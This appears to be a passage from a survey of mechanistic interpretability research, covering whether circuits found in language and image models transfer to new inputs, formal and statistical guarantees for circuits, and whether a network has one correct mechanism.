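| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues treat the last column as the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. When only one circuit transfers, one mechanism might include the other, or the two might partly overlap.

The clearest case is the change between names and letters, where neither circuit transferred to the other kind of prompt in any of the three models. On prompts with letters, GPT-2's circuit for names recovered 56 percent of the logit difference, compared with 83 percent for its circuit for letters. On prompts with names, the circuit for letters recovered 60 percent, compared with 73 percent for the circuit for names.

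Some of the other failures are less convincing. The rule penalizes a circuit only for scoring too low, although a score above 100 percent also departs from the model. In one entity-binding pair, the prompts list eight objects in eight boxes and ask about either the third or the eighth. The circuit for the eighth position scored 96 percent on questions about the third. The rule counts this as a failure because the third position's own circuit scored 108 percent, even though the transferred circuit was closer to the model. A failure can also be reliable but small. On the addition task, no circuit fell short by more than about 3 percentage points.

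Rai and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups before looking for circuits. Their program measures which connections matter for each prompt and groups prompts with similar results, without knowing which task or variant each prompt comes from. When tested on GPT-2 with a mixture of prompts from two tasks, it made seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task.

Variants of one task were harder to separate. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the program mostly kept the two variants apart, but the researchers had to tell it how many groups to make. In four of these pairs, the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants. Random groups showed a boundary between the variants in two of the seven. On the other 129 pairs, the program was not consistently better than random grouping. Its groups are therefore a source of hypotheses about mechanisms,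 which is how Rai and colleagues use them.

### Different circuits that do the same computation

Changing the inputs doesn't always change the circuit much. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for telling animate things from inanimate ones. When the researchers repeated the search in one Qwen model on a smaller, stricter set of prompts, 8,594 of the new circuit's 8,836 connections were also in the old one. *Certified Circuits* (2026) gives a method for proving which components stay in a circuit despite a limited number of changes to the dataset.

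Makou and colleagues, by contrast, found that circuits changed a great deal even though the computation apparently didn't. In their copying task, the model sees five words, then a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They ran the circuit search three times for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, sampling new words each time. Across five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

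The circuits are weak evidence that the models handle rare and common words differently. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band shared more connections than circuits from different bands, but the difference was small. Repeated searches within one band also gave very different results. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections found for a band turned up in all three searches.

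To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added connections from one band's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the other conditions. Connections specialized for rare words should have helped much less with common ones. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

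A test that never finds a difference would give the same result, so the researchers also tried their method on models with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first symbol determines whether the model has to copy a symbol from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall an answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned to do both. In six of these, ablating the later attention heads damaged only the copying, and ablating the later multilayer perceptrons damaged only the recall.

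The table compares these six models with the five Pythia models. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| | Rare and common words | Two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between repeated searches on one condition | 38.5–79.5% | 78.9% |
| Overlap between searches on different conditions | 36.6–76.3% | 21.1% |
| Accuracy gain on other conditions, as a share of the gain on the circuit's own | 81.4–97.0% | −5.6% |

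The method clearly detects two mechanisms when a model has them, at least in small models built for the purpose. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, as with copying, added connections helped almost as much on other bands as on their own.

Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between runs on different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not it came from the same band. These figures are for the layer where swapping worked best, which was usually close to the end of the network, where the model may already have computed the answer. The swaps therefore show that the model represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but they don't show whether it also uses the same computation to reach it.

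### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies agree where they overlap. Rai and colleagues found that every circuit transferred in both directions on only one task, completing a repeated sequence, which is much like copying a word from earlier in a prompt. The failures came from larger changes, such as replacing names with letters or asking about a different position in a list. Makou and colleagues do not address such changes.

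Both studies also give more weight to what a circuit does on new inputs than to which connections it contains. This seems right, because the overlap between two circuits' connections is a poor guide to whether they transfer. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 54 percent for pairs in which both circuits transferred and 55 percent for pairs in which only one did. Even two circuits from separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 58 percent. The overlap was lower, at 45 percent, for the seven pairs in which neither transferred.

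The two studies differ more over one-way transfer, the most common outcome for Rai and colleagues. Makou and colleagues saw something similar in their largest Pythia model, where circuits found on rarer words were 92.1 percent accurate on more common words, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7 percent accurate on rarer ones. They attribute this to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words have more connections. If they are right, transfer can fail in one direction without a second mechanism. Size can't explain the failures Rai and colleagues found, because every circuit in their study kept the same share of connections. Still, counting those 86 pairs as different mechanisms would require further evidence.

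Even a failure in both directions doesn't show whether the algorithm differs or only the components. GPT-2 might use one set of heads for names and another for letters, with both sets running the same algorithm of finding the repeated label and copying the other one. To check this, a researcher would have to identify what each set of heads represents, then test whether the two sets respond alike to matching interventions.

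### True but narrow, or wrong from the start

An explanation that fails on new inputs may still be correct about the original ones, because the model may do something different on the new inputs that the explanation didn't cover. Or the explanation may have been wrong all along, with a mistake that didn't show up on the original inputs.

The toy network from the beginning is an example of the first kind, since the clipped function is correct up to x = 10. The puzzle with two equal inputs is an example of the second, since the explanation credits the wrong input.

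Both explanations predict perfectly in ordinary runs on the original inputs, so those runs can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Swapping values one at a time can reveal the difference, even if every value comes from a run on one of the original inputs. The clipped function still predicts correctly after every such swap, while the puzzle's explanation fails when someone swaps only the input it credits.

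A circuit's failure on other inputs is a problem for anyone who claims to have found the mechanism, though someone who claims only to predict the outputs on the original inputs can reasonably ignore it.

The evidence for real circuits is usually incomplete. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the name circuit on new prompts, including some that repeat both names. On the prompts that repeat both names, the circuit did much better than the full model. One head steers the output away from a repeated name. In the full model, it divides its attention between the later mentions of the two names, but in the circuit it attends mostly to the later mention of the wrong name, so the circuit avoids that name more reliably.

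The original prompts repeat only one name, so this difference couldn't show up there. To test whether the circuit was already wrong about those prompts, a researcher could find the components outside the circuit that make the head divide its attention. They could then run the full model on the original prompts, replacing those components' activations with values from other original prompts. If the model's preference for the right name barely changes, the components don't matter there, and the circuit is correct, but only for a narrow range of prompts. If the preference changes noticeably, the circuit was missing part of the mechanism even on the original prompts.

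Deleting the components would be a weaker test, because others might take over, as the backup heads do in GPT-2. The same problem affects the bracket models. Removing all but four directions hardly changed their predictions on familiar patterns, so the detail removed wasn't necessary there, but the models may still have been using it alongside the coarser features. Replacing the detail with values from another familiar string would give the model misleading information instead of none. If its predictions changed, that would show that it uses the detail.

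The same test is worth running on the romantic objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the name circuit are dormant in ordinary sentences and become active when the object is romantic. If so, the circuit is correct for ordinary sentences and needs only a narrower input domain. But Zhang and colleagues found that the object can affect how strongly GPT-2 avoids the repeated name. If ordinary objects also do this, but too weakly to change the answer, then the circuit is incomplete even for ordinary sentences.

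## Can an explanation come with a proof of what it claims?

Researchers can prove some claims about explanations, but so far the proofs cover small networks, single layers of larger ones, or only the search that produced a circuit. A proof can show that a circuit matches the model on every input in a stated set, even an infinite one, while random testing can show only that mismatches are rare.

### Circuits that match the model throughout a region

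In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits in small image-recognition networks and prove that each circuit agrees with its network across a continuous region of inputs, for example every image that differs from a given photo by at most a small amount in each pixel.

They define two guarantees. A circuit is *input-robust* if it stays close to the network while the input varies over a region Z and the values outside the circuit stay fixed, usually at zero:

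|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

A circuit is *patching-robust* if it stays close while the replacement values vary. The input x now stays fixed, and the parts outside the circuit can take whatever values they have when the network runs on an input z in Z:

|circuit(x, with the rest taken from z) − network(x)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

To apply either definition, one must first choose the output to compare, the region, the replacement values and the tolerance δ. These are the four parts of an indexed explanation.

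For example, the first two units of the toy network N meet both definitions with no error if every input, including those that supply replacement values, is 10 or less.

Verifiers normally check a single network, but these definitions compare two, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network. For input-robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier searches the region for an input on which their outputs differ by more than δ. For patching-robustness, the full network receives z, the circuit receives x, and extra connections copy the omitted parts' activations from the full network to the circuit. A merged network only has to err in the safe direction, but the circuit's output has to stay within δ of the full network's in either direction.

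To find a circuit, their program removes one component at a time, as ACDC does, and leaves it out if the circuit still passes. They compared a version that tests the circuit on three sample images with one that proves input-robustness in a small region around those images.

| Images | Components in the network | Average circuit size, tested on samples | Average circuit size, with proof | Sample-tested circuits that are input-robust |
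|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Small color photos | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Airport runways | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

Most of the sample-tested circuits failed somewhere in the region, although the largest permitted change to the color photos was almost invisible. The circuits with proofs were only slightly larger. Each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, compared with less than half a second for a sample-tested circuit.

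Each circuit's guarantee still covers only tiny changes to three images of the same class, so a proof for three pictures of a 7 does not establish how the network recognizes 7s in general. For digits, signs and photos, the proof also covers only the logit of the correct class. The other logits can change freely, so the circuit could still give a different answer from the network.

The researchers also varied the claim on the digit network, which shows how much the circuit depends on it.

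| What the proof has to establish | Largest change per pixel | Average circuit size, out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct digit's logit stays within 3 of the network's | 0.01 | 12.3 |
| The correct digit's logit stays within 2 | 0.01 | 15.8 |
| The correct digit's logit stays within 0.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| The correct digit's logit stays within 2 | 0.005 | 14.5 |
| The correct digit's logit stays within 2 | 0.05 | 28.8 |
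| The correct digit keeps at least half its lead over the runner-up | 0.01 | 12.0 |
| Every digit's logit stays within 4 | 0.01 | 28.1 |

If the region is wide enough or the property strict enough, the circuit includes almost the whole network and simplifies little. The same happened with patching-robustness on the color photos, where the proved circuits kept about 66 of the 72 components.

### Minimal for which condition?

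A circuit can pass such a test and still contain parts it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality, each relative to the condition the circuit must satisfy.

They illustrate these with a network whose two inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1. It uses XOR, an operation that gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they are the same. The network has six nodes:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
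- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six. The two copies of x1 cancel, as do v4 and v5, so the output is always x2. Suppose a circuit passes if it outputs x2 on all four possible inputs when omitted nodes are set to 0.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of its nodes breaks it | all six nodes |
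| Locally minimal | removing any single node breaks it | v1, v2 and v3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of nodes breaks it | v2 and v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no passing circuit has fewer nodes | v1 |

The circuit of v1, v2 and v3 is only locally minimal because removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is enough by itself. (The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v1 to v5, but removing any one of those five breaks it, so it is locally minimal too.)

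Now suppose the condition requires agreement only when x1 = 0. Then v4 = 0 XOR x2 = x2, so v4 alone also passes. When x1 = 1, v4 gives the wrong answer every time. "The answer comes from v4" is therefore valid under the narrow condition but not the broad one, although the network hasn't changed. Validity also depends on which interventions are allowed. If the omitted nodes take their values from another run, v4 still passes when that run also has x1 = 0, but its answer is reversed when that run has x1 = 1.

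More than one explanation can satisfy even the broad condition. The circuit consisting of v1 and the circuit consisting of v2 and v4 share no nodes, and both are provably right on every input.

This network also shows why small circuits can be hard to find. Adding v2 to v1 breaks the circuit, and adding v3 as well repairs it, so a program that removes one node at a time can get stuck with all three. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit has to be both input-robust and patching-robust, the replacement region includes the input region, and activations can mix freely. Activations mix freely if, whenever one part of the network takes its values from one input and the rest from another, some single input also produces that combination. This is a strong requirement, and the XOR network doesn't meet it, because v2 and v3 are always equal and so no input gives v2 = 0 and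 v3 = 1.

### Proofs about parts of a language model

Verifiers can't yet prove such claims for a whole language model, but researchers have applied verifiers to individual layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied sparse networks trained to stand in for part of a model. Only a few of such a network's units, called *features*, are active at a time, and each has a label based on the inputs that activate it. In one example, slightly rewording a sentence about cultivating a pathogen made features about workplace culture the most active.

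To cover many rewordings at once, they used the model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words. Their region includes the embeddings of each word's synonyms and all the points between them. They then computed an upper limit on the gap between a layer and its replacement. For one replacement in GPT-2's layer 1, they could typically prove that no number in the output was off by more than 1, which is about as much as rewording changed the model's own activations. The proven limits were higher in later layers. A direct search for bad cases also found larger gaps there, so loose proofs weren't the only reason.

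Training the replacement with verification in mind reduced the proved limit for layer 6 by about 90 percent. But only two or three of the replacement's 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 under rewording. This may be partly because the model itself is unstable. Minor rewordings changed its next-word prediction 21 percent of the time, and a faithful account of the model may have to change with them.

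These proofs cover individual layers and don't yet combine into a proof about GPT-2. For each later layer, Ladner and Althoff built the region they checked from sampled activations, so it may not include everything the earlier layers can produce. To connect two layers, they would have to show that every possible output of one falls inside the region checked for the next. At layer 6, that region is still about five times too small to contain them all.

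Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove which word an attention head attends to most. They tested two heads in GPT-2's first layer that were identified in the original name circuit as detecting a repeated name. One head attended as expected on all 60 prompts, and the other on 36. When every number in the embeddings could shift by up to 0.0005, they could prove that the first head's main target stayed the same on all 60 prompts, but they could prove this for the second head on only one. A failed proof doesn't show that the target changes, because the computed limits may be too loose. Even shifts two to four times as large cover only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other word, so the proof doesn't cover any other actual sentence.

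### A guarantee about the search

*Certified Circuits* addresses a different problem, which is that changing a few examples in the dataset can change the result of a circuit search. The method deletes each example with probability p, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component goes into the certified circuit if the runs support including it more than a fraction τ (such as 95 percent) of the time. If they support leaving it out that often, the method certifies that it is out. Otherwise the method abstains, which also keeps the component out of the circuit.

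The guarantee follows from a simple count. Changing an example can affect a run only if the run keeps that example. After r changes, a run keeps none of the changed examples with probability p^r, so at most a fraction 1 − p^r of the votes can change. A component with a share τ of the votes therefore keeps its majority as long as

τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2, which means p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this allows one change. With p = 0.99 and the same τ, it allows 59 changes, because 55 percent of runs keep none of the 59 changed examples, so at most 45 percent of the votes can change.

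This is a little weaker than the paper's claim that the circuit "provably remains unchanged", because the proof covers only the majority vote. In the example with 59 changes, a component's support could fall from 95 percent to just over 50. It would still have a majority, but the method requires 95 percent and would abstain, so the circuit could lose the component.

The researchers tried the method on three tasks with GPT-2. For choosing a name, the certified circuit had 12.9 percent of the model's connections, compared with 30 percent for the ordinary EAP-IG circuit, and both gave the right name every time. For completing a year, the figures were 1 and 4 percent. In the image classifier ResNet-101, repeating the whole procedure with different random deletions gave circuits that overlapped by 97 percent on average. With efficient programming, certification for this classifier took about 2.4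 times as long as one ordinary search. The method doesn't require analyzing the internals of the model or the search program, so it can work with much larger models than a verifier can.

But a stable choice can be wrong. A program that ignored the dataset and always returned the same ten attention heads would pass with a perfect vote, whatever those heads did. The largest certificates for GPT-2 also come from an odd setup, a deletion rate of 99 percent. With 100 examples per task, that leaves one example per run on average and none in more than a third of runs. A guarantee against 59 changes would then hold even if someone replaced more than half the prompts with prompts for another task.

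The accuracy scores don't show that the circuits match the model either. On a set of photos chosen to fool image classifiers, ResNet-101 was right 7 percent of the time and its certified circuits were right 94 percent of the time, so the two must have disagreed on at least 87 percent of the photos, on average. Each circuit was also tested only on photos of its own class, so a circuit that labeled every photo "crocodile" would get a perfect score on the crocodile photos.

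The method does give a reason to distrust components that appear only because of particular examples. This is useful because circuits can vary a lot between repeated searches. But it is evidence about the search, and someone still has to compare the circuit with the model.

### Turning an explanation into a short proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy. Running the model on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but this takes too long for all but the smallest models. Researchers who understand how the model works should be able to get a good lower limit with much less computation.

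The researchers trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no multilayer perceptrons, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Given 7, 12, 40 and 25, for example, the model should answer 40. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The explanation is that the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

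One proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The head's output is a weighted average of contributions from the four positions, so its result on a mixed sequence lies between its results on simpler ones. Gross and colleagues prove that if a model is right on all the simpler versions of 7, 12, 40, 25, such as 7, 7, 40, 25 and 12, 12, 40, 25, it is also right on the original.

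Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Since attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, a proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case within it. It can also replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and assume the worst possible errors.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
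| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without combining related effects first | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A version with a cruder approximation of one part | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The difference between 70.2 and 34.9 percent comes from combining the parts of the model that depend on the same value before looking for the worst case. Suppose two parts contribute y and −y to the output, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. Their sum is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because it uses y = 0 for the first part and y = 10 for the second. Combining the parts first gives 0.

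The researchers prove that each calculation gives a valid lower limit on the model's accuracy, whatever its weights, so a wrong explanation can't lead to a false guarantee. If the explanation doesn't fit the weights, the limit is just lower. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for grading explanations on both accuracy and simplicity. In the experiments, proofs of about the same length usually guaranteed a higher accuracy when the simplification fitted the model better.

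But the guarantee is only an average, so a limit of 95.3 percent allows errors on up to 4.7 percent of sequences. A high limit also doesn't show that the explanation is complete, since the brute-force proof uses no explanation and gives the highest limit.

### How small errors add up

Assuming the worst about everything unexplained is a much stricter test than an ordinary ablation. When Gross and colleagues set one effect of word order on attention to zero, the models' average accuracy changed by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A circuit researcher would reasonably ignore that effect, but a proof still has to allow for the most harmful way it could combine with every other omitted effect.

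These allowances grow quickly. The table of numbers that determines attention in these models is the product of four smaller tables, and one simple pattern accounts for almost all of it, so approximating the product causes little error. But when the researchers approximated each of the four tables separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the computed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

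The error limit we can prove may grow quickly with depth. To carry a limit from one layer to the next, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) multiplies the old limit by the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input, then adds the layer's own error. If each of ten layers can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the limit after the last layer is 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10.23. The real error may be tiny, but proving a smaller limit requires showing why the errors don't build up. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation of this exists.

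The method has not gone much further than this. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that later researchers applied it to small networks trained on group operations (rules for combining things such as rotations), and that a more detailed explanation again gave a better limit for the same proof length. Researchers still had to design those proofs by hand for each model and task. The paper offers a general recipe based on *crosscoders*, which describe the activations of many layers with one shared set of features.

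On a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the recipe gave informative limits for individual multilayer perceptron layers but not for the whole model. One source of error is that several features affect the same neuron at once. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only about 30 percent of the total input from features to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to concentrate this input raised the share to 80 percent but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20 percent. This improved the proof's approximation, but not enough to give a useful limit for the full model.

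### When a proof is out of reach

The guarantees cover different claims, so a stronger proof of one can't stand in for another.

| Source | What it guarantees | Where it applies | Strength | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | a circuit's output stays within δ of the network's | small changes to a few images, or to the images that supply replacement values | no exceptions | image networks with 8 to 72 components |
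| Ladner and Althoff | a sparse replacement stays within δ of part of a model | a region around sampled activations | no exceptions | single layers of language models |
| *Certified Circuits* | most runs of a search still include or exclude a component | a limited number of dataset changes | 99.9 percent confidence | GPT-2 and large image classifiers |
| Gross and colleagues | average accuracy is at least a given number | every possible input to the task | certain, but only about the average | transformers with one attention head |

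Someone working with a model of many billions of weights could fairly object that none of this proves anything about how the whole model behaves. For such models, the realistic alternative is a statistical guarantee, whose sample size doesn't depend on the size of the network. The 1,282 random tests that bound a circuit's divergence on all but 5 percent of cases would also be enough for a model a million times larger than GPT-2, as long as someone can run it that many times.

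Rare failures take more tests to rule out. To show with 95 percent confidence that a circuit fails on fewer than one input in a million, a researcher would need about 3 million random tests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to inputs drawn the same way. Someone deliberately looking for a failure doesn't draw inputs at random, so a proof over even a small region gives protection against them that sampling can't.

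Gross and colleagues suggest a third option, heuristic guarantees, which replace the worst case with a typical one. Suppose 10,000 unexplained effects each push an output up or down by 0.01. In the worst case, they all push the same way and change the output by 100. If their directions are unrelated, the typical change is about 1. An argument that treats such effects as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise could give useful estimates for deep networks, where worst-case bounds become useless.

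A heuristic estimate could be badly wrong, even if calculated correctly, if the errors are related in a way nobody has noticed. Training adjusts all the weights together, and an attacker can choose an input that makes many small errors point in the same direction. Some of the certificates for GPT-2's attention heads already rely partly on an estimate. Those for the first layer rest entirely on proved limits, but those for deeper layers also depend on a sampled estimate of one error, enlarged by a safety factor.

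## Is there one correct mechanism, whatever question is asked?

No single simplification of a network is right for every question, but once someone chooses a question, the network determines which simplifications answer it well. The evidence doesn't show that there is no fact about a network's real mechanism, as some researchers infer from the first point, or that a network has exactly one correct explanation, as others infer from the second.

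### Why philosophers tie explanations to questions

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and every why-question involves a contrast. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than Eve, why he ate it rather than throwing it away, or why he ate an apple rather than a pear. A good answer to one question may be useless for the others. "Why did GPT-2 write 'Anna'?" is ambiguous in the same way, because the contrast may be with "Tom" or with a word that isn't a name. The two ablation methods that Miller and colleagues compared correspond roughly to these two questions.

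In 1996, Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism as a system that produces a certain behavior through the interaction of its parts, so one has to name the behavior before identifying the parts. The heart, for example, pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. To explain the pumping, one has to describe the heart muscle and the signals that make it contract, while the sound comes mostly from the valves closing.

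Carl Craver, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), also ties mechanisms to behaviors. Roughly, a part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the behavior and changing the behavior changes the part. But Craver is a realist who thinks the causal structure in the world explains a behavior, whether or not anyone has described it. On his view, people choose which behavior to explain, but which parts produce it is a fact about the world. So tying mechanisms to behaviors doesn't commit anyone to the no-further-fact thesis.

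### One small network with 45,702 explanations

A realist can accept that different questions have different answers, but would be more troubled by one question having thousands of answers. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, using two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. The network was small enough for them to list candidate explanations and test each one.

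They first looked for circuits by deleting everything outside each candidate and checking whether the rest still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. They then tried to label every unit in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent sets of labels, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where the intermediate steps might be. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

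Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

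However, these counts overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. But two different circuits can each be enough to compute XOR, so the explanations conflict only if each circuit is supposed to be *the* circuit.

Different gate labels may also be compatible. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any value above 0 as "true", the unit computes OR, and if we count only 2 as "true", it computes AND. Both labels follow from the fuller description that the unit adds its inputs.

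*All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that, in large models, many of them must produce nearly the same output. Even 40 connections allow about 1.1 trillion circuits. If their scores all lie between 0 and 100, and we treat scores within 0.001 of each other as equal, an average of 11 million circuits share each distinguishable score. Matching the model's output is therefore weak evidence that a particular circuit is special.

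### Fitting an explanation to a set of questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" that seemed to track the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without accounting for chance. Interpretability methods can also find apparent explanations in networks with random weights, and the paper proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates to guard against this.

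The researcher first fixes the questions and how much weight each one gets, the kinds of explanation that are allowed, and the measure of error. The score of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions q:

L(e) = average of D(the network's result on q, e's prediction for q).

The best explanation is the one with the lowest score. The framework's only requirement beyond those of an indexed explanation is that the researcher state which explanations were candidates.

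The paper's example is a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. The network has four possible circuits, and any unit outside the circuit is set to 0.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
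| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary runs, three circuits are perfect: A alone, B alone, and A and B together. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, which are equally small and play identical roles. When the questions also cover interventions, only the circuit with both is still perfect.

The framework separates four problems that people often lump together as "fragility".

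| Problem | What happens | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | the explanation changes with the sample or the random seed | repeating the analysis and reporting the uncertainty |
| Misspecification | even the best allowed explanation fits badly | allowing other kinds of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | several conflicting explanations fit equally well | asking more questions or allowing fewer explanations |
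| Mismatch | the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | comparing with random networks, or changing the claim |

One experiment in the paper illustrates the last problem. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from the activations of the language model BERT whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish these results from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights at any layer. The probes' success therefore doesn't show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. Much of the information was probably already available from the words themselves.

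### Weak tests, or no fact to find?

The two-unit network shows that explanations can tie because the test is too weak to separate them. The network has a definite structure with two redundant paths, which a better test reveals. Someone who looked only at ordinary runs might wrongly conclude that it has no particular mechanism.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) looked for such ties in three language models with about one to two billion weights. The questions took two steps to answer, for example "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 units and replaced their activations with values from the first step alone, where the answer is "France". This made the model rank "France" above "Paris", or the equivalent, in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random units never did.

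Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the model's preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had a small preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where its preference was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming.

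The units' effects mostly added up, which would explain why many different groups of units could each change the answer. Suppose each of 12 units reduces the right answer's lead by 1, and the lead is 3.5. Any four units are then enough to change the answer, and there are 495 ways to choose four. A researcher could report these as 495 rival groups, but a single list of the 12 units' contributions accounts for them all. The groups look like rivals because the researcher asked which units are enough to change the answer instead of how much each unit contributes.

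Closer study can also help resolve disagreements between published explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* describes how Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on group operations and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. Wu and colleagues (2024) later found structure that the earlier work had missed, and gave a more complete description that partly unified the two. The original disagreement was therefore poor evidence that there was nothing to discover.

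But better tests don't always select one simple explanation. In the two-unit network, A and B play identical roles, so nothing about the network could make either one alone the real mechanism. The number of paths is still a fact about the network.

Adding questions also makes it harder to find a simple mechanism. The circuit that passed every test above is the whole network, which doesn't help someone who wanted a simpler account. A realist can still call it the one true mechanism, and few people would disagree.

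A realist could instead look for the best balance between accuracy and simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends something like this, along with a preference for explanations that unify many observations. But it lists three ways to measure simplicity: the number of things in an explanation, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. These measures can rank explanations differently, so someone still has to choose one and decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

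### When are two explanations the same?

Before counting rival explanations, a researcher needs to know which ones are really different. Makou and colleagues concluded that their 75 different-looking circuits did the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that circuits found through different but defensible choices of analysis weren't functionally interchangeable.

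In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they estimate equivalence from a sample, without needing to know what either explanation is.

One test of whether two models work the same way starts by making variants of each, changing only parts outside the circuit it uses for the task. These changes shouldn't affect how the model does the task. The test then measures how similar the models and variants are by how well a linear function can turn one's internal activations into another's. If the two models work differently, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other model. If they work the same way, each should be about equally likely to resemble the other model more.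 A score near 0 means the models are easy to tell apart, and a score near 1 means they are hard to tell apart.

Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known answers. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built transformers by hand for six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same algorithm scored high when compared with one another. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflected degrees of similarity, at least when the researchers knew what to look for.

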